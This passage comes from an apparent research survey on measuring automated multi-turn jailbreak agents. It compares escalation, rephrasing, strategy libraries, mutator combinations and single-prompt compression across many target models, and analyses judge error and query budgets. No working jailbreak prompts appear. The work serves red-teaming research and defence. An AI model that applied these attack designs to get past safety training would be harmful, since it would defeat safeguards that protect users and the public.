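*FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from both an automated judge and trained experts. Its agent, from Meta, writes its own opening queries from a list of prohibited topics and continues them into conversations with text and images. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these conversations that break a policy, not the share of a fixed set of requests. On Llama 4 Maverick, the judge found violations in 21.7% of 3,900 conversations. The experts labelled 1,000 of those conversations, with one expert per conversation, and found violations in 27.4%.

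The researchers also compared a single-turn version of FERRET with an earlier single-turn method, FLIRT:

| Attack | Automated judge | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| FERRET, multi-turn | 21.7% | 27.4% |
| FERRET, single-turn | 13.7% | 6.0% |
| FLIRT, single-turn | 12.8% | 4.8% |

Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that the human labels support the automated results. Both put the three in the same order, but the success rates differ. The judge's figure was lower than the human figure for conversations but more than twice the human figure for single queries. Conversations raised FERRET's success rate by a factor of 1.6 according to the automated scores and 4.6 according to the human labels, so the automated scores greatly underestimated their effect.

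The check is also weak evidence that FERRET beats FLIRT in a single turn. The experts labelled 250 queries from each method, so 6.0% and 4.8% correspond to 15 and 12 successes. Only one expert labelled each conversation, so we don't know how often the experts would have disagreed. Comparing overall rates can also hide errors that cancel out. A judge that wrongly accepts 50 replies and wrongly rejects 50 others makes 100 mistakes but still gets the right overall rate, so a full validation compares the labels reply by reply.

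### What a report must state

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and avoided comparing numbers across papers when the protocols measured different quantities. For two success rates to be comparable, their reports need to state at least the following:

- What counts as a success, with the score threshold, and whether the rate is a share of requests, conversations or single replies.
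- Which requests the attack used and how the researchers chose them.
- The target's exact version, system prompt and sampling settings, and whether it remembered earlier turns.
- The limit on target queries, with retries, restarts, deleted exchanges and warm-up included, and the rule for stopping.
- The number of attacker-model calls and judge calls, each counted separately.
- The success rate of the unchanged requests with the same number of replies.
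- Which judge steered the attack and which gave the final score, with the model and instructions for each, and which replies the final judge saw.
- The final judge's error rates against human labels, separately for each attack and target.
- How much the results vary when the researchers repeat the whole experiment.

A success rate at one budget is not enough to compare two attacks, because their order can reverse as the budget grows. He and colleagues recommend plotting success at every budget up to the limit. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend fixing the budgets in advance, which also prevents researchers from picking the one that makes their method look best. Success also depends on the attack's settings, and *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a single figure is incomplete without the spread of results across the variants that the researchers tested.

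Readers can rarely tell from a published percentage how success and queries were counted. Nguyen and colleagues therefore ask researchers to save every query and reply in order, including failed calls, along with the scores the agent used to decide whether to continue or stop. Others can then apply a new judge to the saved replies or calculate the result for a smaller query budget. Finding out what the agent would have tried with a different in-loop judge still requires a new run.

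## What changing strategy adds to success and to cost

The usual case for agents that change strategy is a short argument:

1. Agents that change strategy succeed on more requests than agents that keep to one.
2. The comparisons behind that claim held everything else equal.
3. So the changes of strategy cause the extra successes.

Most published results agree with premise 1. Premise 2 is much less certain, because a new agent usually differs from earlier ones in its judge, attacker model and budget as well as in how it chooses strategies. The conclusion also assumes that the gain comes from changing strategy rather than from starting over. An agent that tries five strategies starts over five times, and doing so with the same strategy might have worked just as well.

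To find out what changing strategy adds, researchers have to vary it inside a single system, because comparisons between complete methods can't isolate its effect. Li, He and colleagues report that Mastermind, averaged over 15 target models, succeeded on 87% of HarmBench requests, against 70% for *X-Teaming* and 37% for Crescendo. Their version of Crescendo reached 44% on GPT-4o, while the version that Zhang and colleagues built reached 74% to 79%. The two groups used different parts of HarmBench and different judging instructions, so their figures needn't match, but the gap of at least 30 points is wider than Mastermind's 17-point lead over *X-Teaming*.

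### Three versions of one agent

The closest thing to a controlled test comes from Li and colleagues, who built a version of *X-Teaming* for each of their three grades of control. DeepSeek-V3 was the attacker model throughout. All three versions attacked the same 100 requests from JailbreakBench, with a limit of seven turns and the same number of retries. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success. These are the success rates, in percent:

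| Target | Fixed schedule | Optimisation from feedback | Reasoning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77 | 81 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 54 | 64 | 82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47 | 60 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 27 | 34 | 47 |

On average, optimisation raises the success rate by 8.5 points over the fixed schedule, and the reasoning agent adds another 14.5. Some of the gains could be chance on their own (on DeepSeek-V3, optimisation succeeded on only four more requests). But the rate rises at both steps on all four targets, which is unlikely to be chance, so Premise 1 holds here.

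The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any single component, because each step changes several things at once. The first step adds both a pool of plans and the bandit rule that picks among them. The second replaces the bandit with a language model, which also receives the full history, while the bandit received only scores. Li and colleagues describe the result as a comparison of configurations "rather than an isolation of individual components".

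A few extra comparisons would have separated these effects. Choosing plans at random from the pool would show the benefit of having several plans, apart from any skill in choosing. Repeated runs of the single plan would show how much of the gain comes from fresh starts. Testing a language model that saw only the scores would show whether the reasoning agent does better because it reasons or because it has more information. The bandit may also be a weak baseline, since seven turns give it very few observations unless it carries its estimates from one request to the next.

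The budgets may not have been equal either. *X-Teaming* normally applies its seven-turn limit to each plan, so an agent with a pool of plans could send more queries without exceeding the limit. Li and colleagues state that the three versions had the same interaction budget, but they don't report how many queries each version used.

The test supports a claim about the combined effect of having several plans, a language model to choose among them and access to the full history. Together, these raised success by 20 to 28 points over following one plan to the end.

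### Swapping one component at a time

Zhang and colleagues instead started with Crescendo and replaced one part at a time with its counterpart from another attack, using GPT-4o as the target and allowing at most 20 interactions per request. They compared generators first, because these write the queries, and kept the best one. They then did the same for refinement methods, followed by flow controllers. Crescendo's generator was the best of the five, and replacing it lowered success substantially. Changing the refinement method or flow controller made only a moderate difference.

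In this test, "generation" includes an agent's strategy as well as the writing of its queries, so the large share of variation it explains doesn't show that rules for changing course matter little. Replacing Crescendo's generator with ActorBreaker's also replaces gradual escalation with a different approach. The test therefore can't separate the effect of Crescendo's strategy from the effect of its writing.

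None of the combinations could switch plans either. Zhang and colleagues limited every generator to one plan so that the parts would be interchangeable. *X-Teaming*'s generator used only the first of its strategies, and ActorBreaker's used only one of its starting points. The test therefore measures which single plan works best and how well an agent can repair it, but not what a second plan would have added.

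Zhang and colleagues' CrescendoX shows how far an agent can get without changing strategy. It combines Crescendo's generator with *X-Teaming*'s refinement and flow control, keeps one strategy and never restarts. Over 21 target models, its success rate averages 71%, against 55% for Crescendo and 51% for *X-Teaming* with a single plan. On GPT-5, CrescendoX reached 39%, Crescendo 25% and single-plan *X-Teaming* 33%. CrescendoX did best on every target except Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, where plain Crescendo beat it.

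Better repair and control of retries added about 16 points on average without any change of strategy. That is about as much as the reasoning agent added to the optimising one in Li and colleagues' test. The comparison is rough and probably overstates CrescendoX's gain a little, because the same type of judge steered the attacks and scored the results. Still, a gain of this size is not by itself evidence that changing strategy caused it.

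### Many strategies or many tries

Zhang and colleagues also tested the hidden assumption. They gave two generators the same refinement and flow control and ran each up to 15 times per request, dropping requests once they had succeeded. Crescendo's generator kept its single strategy, with sampling settings that made its queries vary more from run to run. *X-Teaming*'s generator took a different strategy from a prepared pool each time. Crescendo's generator reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while *X-Teaming*'s climbed more gradually to about the same rate by the end.

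An attacker doesn't seem to need a list of strategies, because random variation within one strategy produces much the same range of queries. Zhang and colleagues support this by comparing the embeddings of queries from different runs. On GPT-4o, the average similarity between opening queries was 0.81 for Crescendo's generator and 0.77 for *X-Teaming*'s. Over all turns, it was 0.815 and 0.809. The prepared strategies made the openings slightly more varied, but the conversations then converged, possibly because they were all heading for the same request.

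These similarities are weak evidence, however. Tests by Song and colleagues showed that embeddings mainly reflect a query's topic, so two sets of queries can look almost equally varied and still differ in approach.

The two generators also differ in more than their source of variety. Crescendo's may write better queries, which would make up for its lack of strategies. A cleaner test would run *X-Teaming*'s generator 15 times with one strategy and 15 times with different ones. The similar final success rates are weaker evidence than the early lead, since two attacks can end up level just because both have succeeded on the easier requests.

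Li and colleagues found that an agent with several plans beats an agent with one, while Zhang and colleagues found that one strategy can match a pool of strategies. These results are compatible because the single strategy in Zhang's test had up to 15 fresh runs, while the single plan in Li's test had no such series. Both results fit the view that variety helps and that it matters less whether the variety comes from a list of named strategies.

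Neither result is evidence against the value of choosing strategies well, though. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, *X-Teaming*'s generator moved to a new strategy on each run without using earlier failures to choose it. Li and colleagues' reasoning agent did use earlier failures to choose its plans, and its advantage over the bandit is the part of their result that random variation doesn't obviously explain.

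A second strategy is worth having if it fails on different requests from the first, which can't be judged from the strategies' names. Suppose strategy A has a 30% chance per try on half the requests and no chance on the rest, while strategy B is the reverse. Ten tries with A succeed on about 49% of all requests, while five tries with each succeed on 83%. If A and B work equally well on the same requests, switching between them adds nothing, and if B is worse than A on all of them, switching lowers the success rate.

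Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that choosing the right strategy can matter a great deal. They tested seven fixed schedules of gradual escalation on seven open models, using 50 AdvBench requests. Every schedule took four steps and ended at the same level of directness, so only the spacing of the increases differed. Evenly spaced increases did best on average, with a final success rate of 90%. But the schedule that did best on Llama 3, at 96%, succeeded on only 28% of requests on Qwen2, where even spacing reached 100%. On Llama 3, the best schedule needed 130 exchanges, while the worst needed 625 and succeeded on 20% of requests.

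An agent that could tell early which schedule suited its target would therefore succeed more often and at lower cost. None of these schedules reacts to the target, so the experiment measures how much the right choice would help without showing that agents make it. Picking the best of the seven schedules after seeing the results also somewhat overstates that benefit.

Li and colleagues varied the number of routes from one to five in ActorAttack, an attack from the researchers behind ActorBreaker. Success rose with more routes on all three targets, but the gains tapered off. Removing the chains of reasoning that lead each conversation from its opening to the request lowered success more than using fewer routes did. They conclude that extra routes mainly raise the chance of finding one that works.

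Gains taper even when the later routes are as good as the first. If each route independently succeeds 40% of the time, one to five routes give 40%, 64%, 78%, 87% and 92%, so the fifth adds only 5 points. Real routes seem to do less well than this, because a request that fails with one route tends to fail with the others too. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, ActorBreaker succeeded on 30.8% of requests on GPT-4o with one starting point and a small budget. Five independent tries at that rate would give 84%, but ActorBreaker reached 64.8% with five starting points and a larger budget.

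### The Jev-Guided Strategy Bandit

Tan and colleagues compared the whole JSB agent with PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, giving each the same attacker model and ten target queries. On 100 AdvBench requests, averaged over five open models, JSB succeeded on 84.4%, TAP on 72.6%, AutoDAN-Turbo on 59.6% and PAIR on 58.8%. On 100 MaliciousInstruct requests, JSB reached 95.2% and TAP 87.0%. JSB's lead was smaller on three commercial models, at 54.3% against 48.0%. Tan and colleagues did not run JSB with switching or reseeding turned off, so their results don't show how much either contributes.

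AutoDAN-Turbo had a list of 55 strategies and PAIR had no list, yet they scored almost the same on AdvBench, so a long list was evidently not enough to outperform other attacks. AutoDAN-Turbo had built its library against Llama 2 7B, an older and smaller model, which may partly explain its poor result.

The agents also used different in-loop judges. PAIR and TAP used GPT-4o mini, AutoDAN-Turbo used a scorer based on Gemma, and JSB used Jev. The in-loop judge steers the search and, if no reply reaches the stopping threshold, picks which of the ten replies goes to the final judge. Two agents could therefore collect equally good replies but get different success rates because one agent's judge was better at picking the best reply.

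After five queries, JSB already led its strongest rival by 12 points on Qwen2.5 7B, 13 on Baichuan2 7B and 14 on Gemma 2 9B. After ten, the leads were 10, 18 and 5 points. If JSB's six threads take turns, its first five queries are all openings, so switching can't explain the early lead. The lead must then come from the varied openings, the instructions that tell the attacker model which approach to use, or Jev's choice among the five replies.

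The later search, in which threads do switch and reseed, added little on the open models, where going from 10 to 40 queries raised JSB's average from 84.4% to 86.8%. On Claude Haiku 5.5, where there was more room for improvement, JSB rose from 19% to 31%. But TAP, which has no rule for switching strategies, rose from 15% to 25% over the same range, so much of JSB's increase may come simply from having more tries.

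JSB's strategy list seems to help most when the attacker model is weak. When Tan and colleagues replaced Mixtral 8x7B with Vicuna 13B as the attacker and targeted Qwen2.5 7B again, JSB's success rate fell from 86% to 78%, while TAP's fell from 76% to 32%. Telling a weak model to use a certain approach may give it ideas it wouldn't produce on its own. That would be a benefit of naming strategies, though not necessarily of switching between them, and the evidence comes from a single target.

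### Mastermind

Mastermind's ablation is more informative because it adds the parts one by one. Li, He and colleagues ran it on GPT-5, their most resistant target, with 50 HarmBench requests:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Query writer alone | 30% |
| With a planner | 46% |
| With a planner and a controller | 56% |
| With the strategy library as well | 66% |

The three additions raise the number of successful requests by eight, five and five. More than half of the total gain came before the agent had any stored strategies to use. The planner sets the conversation's direction, and the controller detects failed steps and has them repaired. The library's ten-point gain comes from only five requests, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

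The library appears to contribute more in a separate test. Li, He and colleagues removed random parts of it and found that the success rate rose steadily with the share they kept, from about 36% with no strategies to 66% with all of them. A steady rise across six library sizes is better evidence than a single increase between two sizes.

The two tests give different success rates without stored strategies, however. Mastermind reached 56% with a planner and a controller but no library, and only about 36% with an empty library. This may be because the version without a library rethinks its plan after a failure, while a search over combinations of strategies has nothing to combine when the library is empty. If so, stored strategies add about 30 points for an agent that can't revise its plans and about 10 for one that can.

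In the step-by-step ablation, the choice of planner model affected success more than the library did. Mastermind succeeded on roughly 65% of requests on GPT-5 with DeepSeek V3 as the planner, but only roughly 30% with Llama 3.3 70B, no better than the query writer alone. A library of good strategies appears to help little if the planner can't turn them into a workable plan.

The ablation also does not compare how many queries each version uses. A version that searches over combinations may hold several conversations for one request, so some of its advantage could again come from extra tries.

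### When strategies combine

Using two strategies at once usually brings no further gain. Bugnot and colleagues tried their pairs of mutators on 520 AdvBench requests and three models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a DeepSeek model). Only a small fraction of the pairs passed their test for success, which required both transformations to survive in the final prompt and the pair to beat the better of its two members.

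The pairs that passed varied by model. Some mutators did little alone but made the mutator they were paired with more effective. The newer models were generally harder to attack but remained vulnerable to certain pairs. Order can also matter, because a paraphrase applied after an obfuscation may undo it.

The test for success is lenient in two ways. First, it requires no minimum margin, so with 132 pairs and three models, some pairs will beat their members by luck. Second, it compares the pair's success rate on the prompts where both transformations survived with each member's success rate on all the prompts. If the transformations survive more often on easy requests, this comparison favors the pair. Both problems would make combinations look better than they are, so the finding that most combinations fail is more reliable than the finding that some succeed.

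Bugnot and colleagues excluded any adaptive choice of pairs and regard their results as a lower bound on the threat. An agent that learned which pairs work on its target could concentrate on the few that help, but it would use queries on failed pairs while finding them. Mastermind's crossover has the same problem, as does any other mutation that merges strategies without checking whether they are compatible.

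Some agents try to avoid bad combinations of strategies before sending anything. *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling and Combination* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes HACA, which attacks models that accept images as well as text. HACA has 30 strategies in six groups, with three groups for text and three for images. A language model planner picks one strategy from each group, which allows 15,625 combinations. The planner is instructed to favour text and image strategies that support each other and to rule out those that would undo one another.

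HACA's average success rate was 95.48% on five models. That figure reflects the whole method, including the six simultaneous strategies and the use of images. To measure the planner's contribution, one could compare its success rate and number of queries with those of six strategies drawn at random from the same groups. A planner that mostly avoids clashes between strategies would probably save queries even if random choice eventually succeeded on nearly as many requests.

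### More successes or faster ones

An agent that chooses strategies well can gain in two ways. It may succeed on requests that were previously out of reach, or it may succeed on the same requests sooner. Let *u* be the share of requests on which an attack can never succeed, and suppose that each query on any other request succeeds independently with probability *p*. With a budget of *B* queries:

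ASR = (1 − *u*) × [1 − (1 − *p*)ᴮ]

Choosing better among existing strategies raises *p*, and adding one that works where all the others fail lowers *u*. As the budget grows, the success rate depends less on *p* and eventually only on *u*.

Depending on the query budget, the same improvement can mainly raise success or mainly reduce the number of queries. Suppose *u* is zero and better choices raise *p* from 0.2 to 0.4. With two queries per request, success rises from 36% to 64%. With up to 20, success rises only from 99% to nearly 100%, but the average number of queries falls from about 5 to 2.5.

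The test of repeated runs by Zhang and colleagues looks like a difference in speed, since one generator led early and the other caught up. JSB's results on open models point the same way, with most of the success arriving in the first ten queries. Tan and colleagues also varied the score at which JSB stops, which shows what the last successes cost:

| Stopping threshold | Success rate | Average queries per request | Extra queries per extra success |
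|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 6.7 | – |
| 0.7 | 87.8% | 8.9 | 48 |
| 0.8 | 90.6% | 13.0 | 146 |
| 0.9 | No higher | 22.3 | No extra successes |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 4.1 queries per request. Over 100 requests, that is 410 more queries for 2.8 more successes, or about 146 queries per additional success. The average across all successes at that threshold is only about 14 queries, which greatly understates how many the additional ones take. Some of the additional successes come from continuing past a reply that the final judge would reject, rather than from finding a better strategy.

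Query counts also leave out the computation needed to choose a strategy. A bandit rule needs almost none, while a reasoning agent uses a language model to read the history and decide. Mastermind used 200 practice requests on another model to build its library, and AutoDAN-Turbo used 150. Building a library adds little work per request for an attacker with thousands of requests, but for a handful it may take more work than the library saves.

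On weakly defended models, most of the measurable gain is in speed, because a simple attack with enough tries succeeds on many of the same requests. The gain in success looks larger on better-defended models, at 20 points on Gemini 3.1 Flash for the reasoning agent and 36 points on GPT-5 for the complete Mastermind. But each figure comes from a single budget and includes the effects of planning, repair and extra information as well as changes of strategy, so nobody can yet tell from them whether the simpler versions would have matched these results with more queries. The distinction between speed and success matters less for a provider that suspends accounts after a few suspicious queries, because an attack that succeeds sooner is also more likely to succeed before the suspension.

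## Whether the conversation matters or only the number of attempts

Multi-turn attacks often succeed on requests that the target refuses when asked directly. One explanation is that the earlier dialogue makes a request the target would normally refuse look like the next step in a harmless discussion. Another is that each turn is one more attempt, and even a small chance of success per attempt adds up.

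The two explanations make different predictions:

| Test | If the context matters | If only the tries matter |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the request once per turn | Succeeds less often than the conversation | Succeeds about as often |
| Reorder the earlier questions | Success changes | Success stays about the same |
| Send the last query alone in a new conversation | Mostly fails | Works about as well as before |

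Li and colleagues split the context explanation into two hypotheses. Under the accumulation hypothesis, a long dialogue weakens the target's safety behaviour whatever it contains. Under the organisation hypothesis, the dialogue has to lead towards the harmful request. The distinction matters for the second test because reordering a dialogue doesn't change its length.

### Persistence against escalation

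Li and colleagues ran the first test on 100 requests from JailbreakBench. One attacker sent each request directly. Another used Persistence, their repeated minor rephrasing, up to ten times. The third used Foot-in-the-Door, which begins with safe, related topics and gradually becomes more sensitive, also within ten turns. The scoring was the same as in their comparison of three *X-Teaming* versions. These are the success rates, in percent:

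| Target | Direct request | Persistence | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34 | 37 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43 | 45 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 18 | 71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 9 | 44 |

Persistence added only 2 to 6 points over the direct request, while escalation added at least 35 points over persistence. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the explanation that only the number of attempts matters, in which any ten attempts work equally well. It also counts against the accumulation explanation, since the persistent attacker's conversation was of similar length.

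This result is weaker evidence against repeated attempts in general. If every request had a 12% chance of success per attempt on GPT-4o and the attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed 72% of the time, almost exactly the rate that escalation reached. The ten rephrasings achieved only what one or two independent attempts would have. Their wording was nearly the same, so when one failed, the others probably did too, and the earlier refusals in the conversation may have made another refusal more likely. Ten varied queries in ten fresh conversations would have been a fairer comparison with escalation.

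The judge may also have favoured escalation. Foot-in-the-Door's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% under Zhang and colleagues' three-judge rule. Li and colleagues used a different judge, so their figure might not fall as far. But they counted a request as a success if any reply scored 4 or more out of 5, and an escalating conversation produces many replies that approach the harmful topic without fulfilling the request.

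*MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks, compared conversations with single adversarial prompts for the same harmful requests, allowing one attempt each. The conversations exposed more weaknesses, but perhaps partly because their queries were better, since a different method wrote the single prompts.

### The same kinds of question in a different order

For the second test, Li and colleagues had the attacker ask a series of auxiliary questions before the harmful one. Each question came with a label for how malicious it was. The number of turns stayed the same, but the levels either rose steadily, stayed low throughout or came in random order. The final requests were 50 from AdvBench, so each request is worth two percentage points:

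| Target | Rising levels | Low levels repeated | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96 | 96 | 24 |
| Vicuna 13B | 100 | 100 | 28 |
| Mistral | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| ChatGLM | 74 | 66 | 60 |
| Qwen2 | 100 | 96 | 94 |
| Llama 3 | 82 | 46 | 48 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72 | 48 | 66 |

The Llama 3 results most clearly support the idea that the way the conversation is organised matters. With the same number of turns, the rising order succeeded on 17 more requests than the random order and 18 more than the repeated mild questions.

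On the two Vicuna models, a rising order was no better than repeating mild questions, but a random order was far worse. A random order can put a blunt question near the start, which may set off refusals that affect the rest of the conversation. Similarly, in attacks by He and colleagues, successful conversations typically began with harmless queries, while some failed ones became openly harmful too soon.

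Order made little difference on Qwen2, where the best and worst arrangements differed by only three requests. This is consistent with both the tries explanation and accumulation. Li and colleagues also report how much each arrangement raised the success rate. Subtracting those gains from the final rates gives a starting rate of zero on Qwen2 for all three arrangements, so the earlier questions seem to have helped a great deal, whatever their order. On Mistral, the same subtraction gives a starting rate of 68%, which left less room for any arrangement to help.

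The exact ties on the Vicuna models and Mistral deserve less weight. In each case, the tied arrangements also have the same reported gain and the same average harmfulness score to two decimal places. That would be a surprising coincidence for separate runs, so some results may have been shared or duplicated.

### The same reply after more or less dialogue

These tests compare success rates, which don't measure how the target processes the dialogue. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) examined this directly in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, using the internal states of Llama 3 8B and of a version with extra training against single-turn jailbreaks. They took five successful Crescendo conversations, kept the final harmful reply fixed, and varied how many of the earlier turns the model received with it.

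A classifier trained on the model's internal states for ordinary harmful and harmless replies labelled each token of the final reply as harmful or harmless. It generally labelled fewer tokens harmful as the number of earlier turns grew, and the sharpest drop usually came with the first added turn.

This is the most direct evidence for the context explanation, because the reply stays the same and there are no repeated attempts. But it rests on five attacks against two versions of one small model. It also measures how the model represents an existing reply, which may differ from how likely the model is to write it.

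Bullwinkel and colleagues then put the whole dialogue into a single user message. The classifier's results were almost identical, and the attack generally still worked. The attack therefore seems to depend on the text of the dialogue and very little on whether the target wrote the earlier replies.

*One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim et al., 2025) reports a related result on a larger scale. Its method, M2S (multi-turn to single-turn), compressed 537 jailbreak conversations by human testers into single prompts that contained the testers' messages but none of the target's replies. On GPT-4o, the single prompts succeeded 89.0% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the original conversations.

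That comparison gives M2S extra tries because it sets the best of three single-prompt versions against one replay of the conversation. Individually, the three versions succeeded between 68.2% and 85.8% of the time on GPT-4o. On Llama 3 70B, all three did worse than the conversations. Some tactics, such as following up on a refusal, seemed to need a real exchange.

M2S is good evidence that many attacks don't need the target to reply between messages. The earlier messages may still matter, since the single prompt contains them.

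### The effective horizon

In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, published in October 2026, Wei, Lee and Erichson measured how much of a conversation an attack needs. They took the last few queries of a finished attack and sent them, word for word, in a new conversation, where the target wrote new replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final queries that recovers the original score.

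Suppose the attack reached score *v* at turn *j*, and a replay of the last *k* queries reaches *v*ₖ. With a small tolerance ε:

Effective horizon = the smallest *k* for which *v*ₖ ≥ *v* − ε

Dividing the horizon by *j* gives a ratio that makes conversations of different lengths comparable. A ratio of 1 means the attack needed every query.

In one *X-Teaming* conversation, the five replies scored 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5. In a new conversation, the last query alone scored 4, which was not enough, but the last two together scored 5. The effective horizon is therefore 2 of the 5 queries, a ratio of 0.4.

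By this measure, about half of the queries were enough, on average, in successful attacks by *X-Teaming* and the trained attacker TROJail. In attacks on 1,500 harmful requests, *X-Teaming* had 111 successes that took five turns, with an average ratio of 0.51.

The ratio for a five-turn attack would be close to 0.2 if only the number of attempts mattered, because the last query would usually work alone, and close to 1 if the whole conversation mattered. A ratio of 0.51 means that the average five-turn success needed its last two or three queries, which supports the context explanation, but only for recent context.

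Shorter attacks often needed no context. For a two-turn attack, the ratio is 0.5 if the last query alone was enough and 1 if it wasn't. The reported averages of 0.73 for *X-Teaming* and 0.68 for TROJail therefore mean that the last query was enough in about 54% and 64% of cases.

Jailbreaks may not be the only conversations in which a short history is enough. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models often handled ordinary conversations about as well with a reduced history as with the full one, partly because many follow-up questions contain all the instructions a model needs.

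The measure can also underestimate horizons, because a target's replies vary and the definition picks the first run of queries that happens to recover the score. Suppose an attack needs all five of its queries, but each of the four shorter runs has a 20% chance of reaching the score by luck. The measured horizon would then be too short 59% of the time. If no replay recovers the score, the horizon is undefined, so an average of horizons leaves out attacks that depended on the target's original replies. Replaying each run several times would reduce the underestimation, as the researchers acknowledge.

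### Value for search and value as context

*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* cautions that recovering an attack after removing turns is different from discovering it without them. The removed turns may have shown the attacker how the target responds, and so led it to the queries that worked.

An earlier turn can therefore help in two ways. It has search value if the target's reply helps the attacker write a better query later. It has context value if its presence in the conversation makes the target more likely to comply. Replays measure only context value, because the search is already over.

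To put this more exactly, let *p*(*q*, *C*) be the chance that query *q* succeeds when the target has dialogue *C* in its context. Let *q*₀ be the query the attacker would write without seeing any replies, and *q*₁ the last query of the actual attack. For the earlier turns as a whole:

Search value = *p*(*q*₁, no dialogue) − *p*(*q*₀, no dialogue)

Context value = *p*(*q*₁, *C*) − *p*(*q*₁, no dialogue)

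Suppose *q*₀ succeeds 10% of the time, *q*₁ alone 30%, and *q*₁ with its dialogue 70%. The earlier turns contributed 20 points through search and 40 as context. This split works badly for Crescendo, whose last query often refers to the target's previous reply and may make no sense alone. The calculated search contribution would be near zero or negative, even though the attacker needed that reply to write the query.

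The deletion test of He and colleagues, in which 47.1% of deletions made a successful attack fail, also measures the value of context. If only the number of attempts mattered, deletions would make attacks fail no more often than chance. Measuring that chance rate would require a control in which the target answers again with nothing deleted.

Evidence for search value is less direct. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* found that giving queries before the horizon less credit when training attackers improved all nine results, but giving them no credit made four of the nine worse. This suggests that the early queries helped the attackers find the later ones.

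An attacker can also do its searching before the attack, through training. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) describes an attacker trained with reinforcement learning to jailbreak another AI agent. Its success rate on the hardest tasks peaked during training at 73.1% with a single message and 77.4% with up to three turns, so allowing a conversation added only 4.3 percentage points for this trained attacker.

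Context can also hurt an attack. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* gave failed *X-Teaming* attacks five more turns. Continuing from the full conversation raised the success rate by an average of 8.8 points over six targets. Returning to the best-scoring turn with its full history raised it by 10.5 points, and returning with only the queries inside the effective horizon raised it by 17.4. The gains were smaller when more of the conversation was kept, the opposite of what we would expect if attacks worked by accumulating context.

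However, finding the horizon takes extra queries, and the attack continues from a replay that has already reached the desired score, so some of the gain could come from the additional tries. Shortening the history added 5 points for ActorBreaker but took about 40% more target queries. For *X-Teaming*, it took slightly fewer queries overall because the attacks ended sooner.

### How to separate the explanations

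The results show that the number of attempts doesn't fully explain why attacks succeed, at least where rephrasing failed or order mattered as much as it did on Llama 3. They don't establish how much of a typical attack's success comes from context, because none of these studies varied what the attacker sees independently of what the target remembers.

An experiment could do this with one attacker model, one judge and the same number of target queries in four conditions:

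| | Target remembers the dialogue | Target starts fresh each time |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker reads the replies | Tries, search and context | Tries and search |
| Attacker does not read the replies | Tries and context | Tries only |

Among existing attacks, Crescendo belongs in the top left cell, PAIR in the top right, SEMA in the bottom left, and sending an unchanged request many times in the bottom right. Comparing their published success rates can't answer the question because the attacks differ in too many other ways. In the new experiment, the attacker would also have to know whether the target remembers the conversation, so that it doesn't refer to replies the target can't see.

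If all four success rates were similar, the number of attempts would be enough to explain them. A gap between the columns would measure the effect of context, and a gap between the rows would measure the effect of search.

A replay experiment could then test which property of the context matters, using a design like that of *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), a paper from outside jailbreak research. It replays finished conversations with changes to the assistant's earlier replies and includes a control of matching length. The user's messages stay fixed, so the design excludes any effect that comes from the user adapting to different replies.

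For jailbreaks, a test would keep the last query fixed and precede it with the real dialogue, the same turns in a different order, an unrelated dialogue of equal length, or nothing. If the unrelated dialogue worked as well as the real one, and both worked better than nothing, that would support accumulation. If only the real dialogue in its original order worked, that would support organisation. Reliably distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 70% one would take about 90 replays per condition.

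## What a black-box search over strategies cannot find

When a jailbreak agent fails on every request, we learn that its own attempts failed. It is tempting to conclude that the target is safe, but that doesn't follow:

1. The agent sends only queries that its attacker model can write, using strategies it already has or can invent.
2. It stops when its query budget runs out.
3. It decides what to send next by reading the target's text replies.
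4. The target may produce the forbidden content in response to a query the agent never sent.
5. A failed search therefore doesn't show that the target is safe.

The first three steps follow from the definition of a black-box agent, but the claim about unsent queries needs evidence, and there is plenty. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, most of which had looked nearly perfect until someone tuned an attack to them. They think an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

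The same argument applies to every finite test. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. The useful questions are which failures a given search was bound to miss and how common they might be.

For the same reason, the attack success rate is a lower bound on vulnerability. If an agent gets harmful content for 20 of 100 requests, at least 20 of them have an attack that works, and perhaps all 100 do. This holds only if the 20 successes are real, since a lenient judge can push the reported rate above the true one. The definition of "vulnerable" also needs a minimum failure rate, because a model that samples its text may refuse a request many times and then answer it. Nguyen and colleagues found this when they repeated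 unchanged requests without a jailbreak, and they suggest that safety training had made harmful replies rare but not impossible, which they call "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion".

### What 300 failed tries establish

If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

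*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

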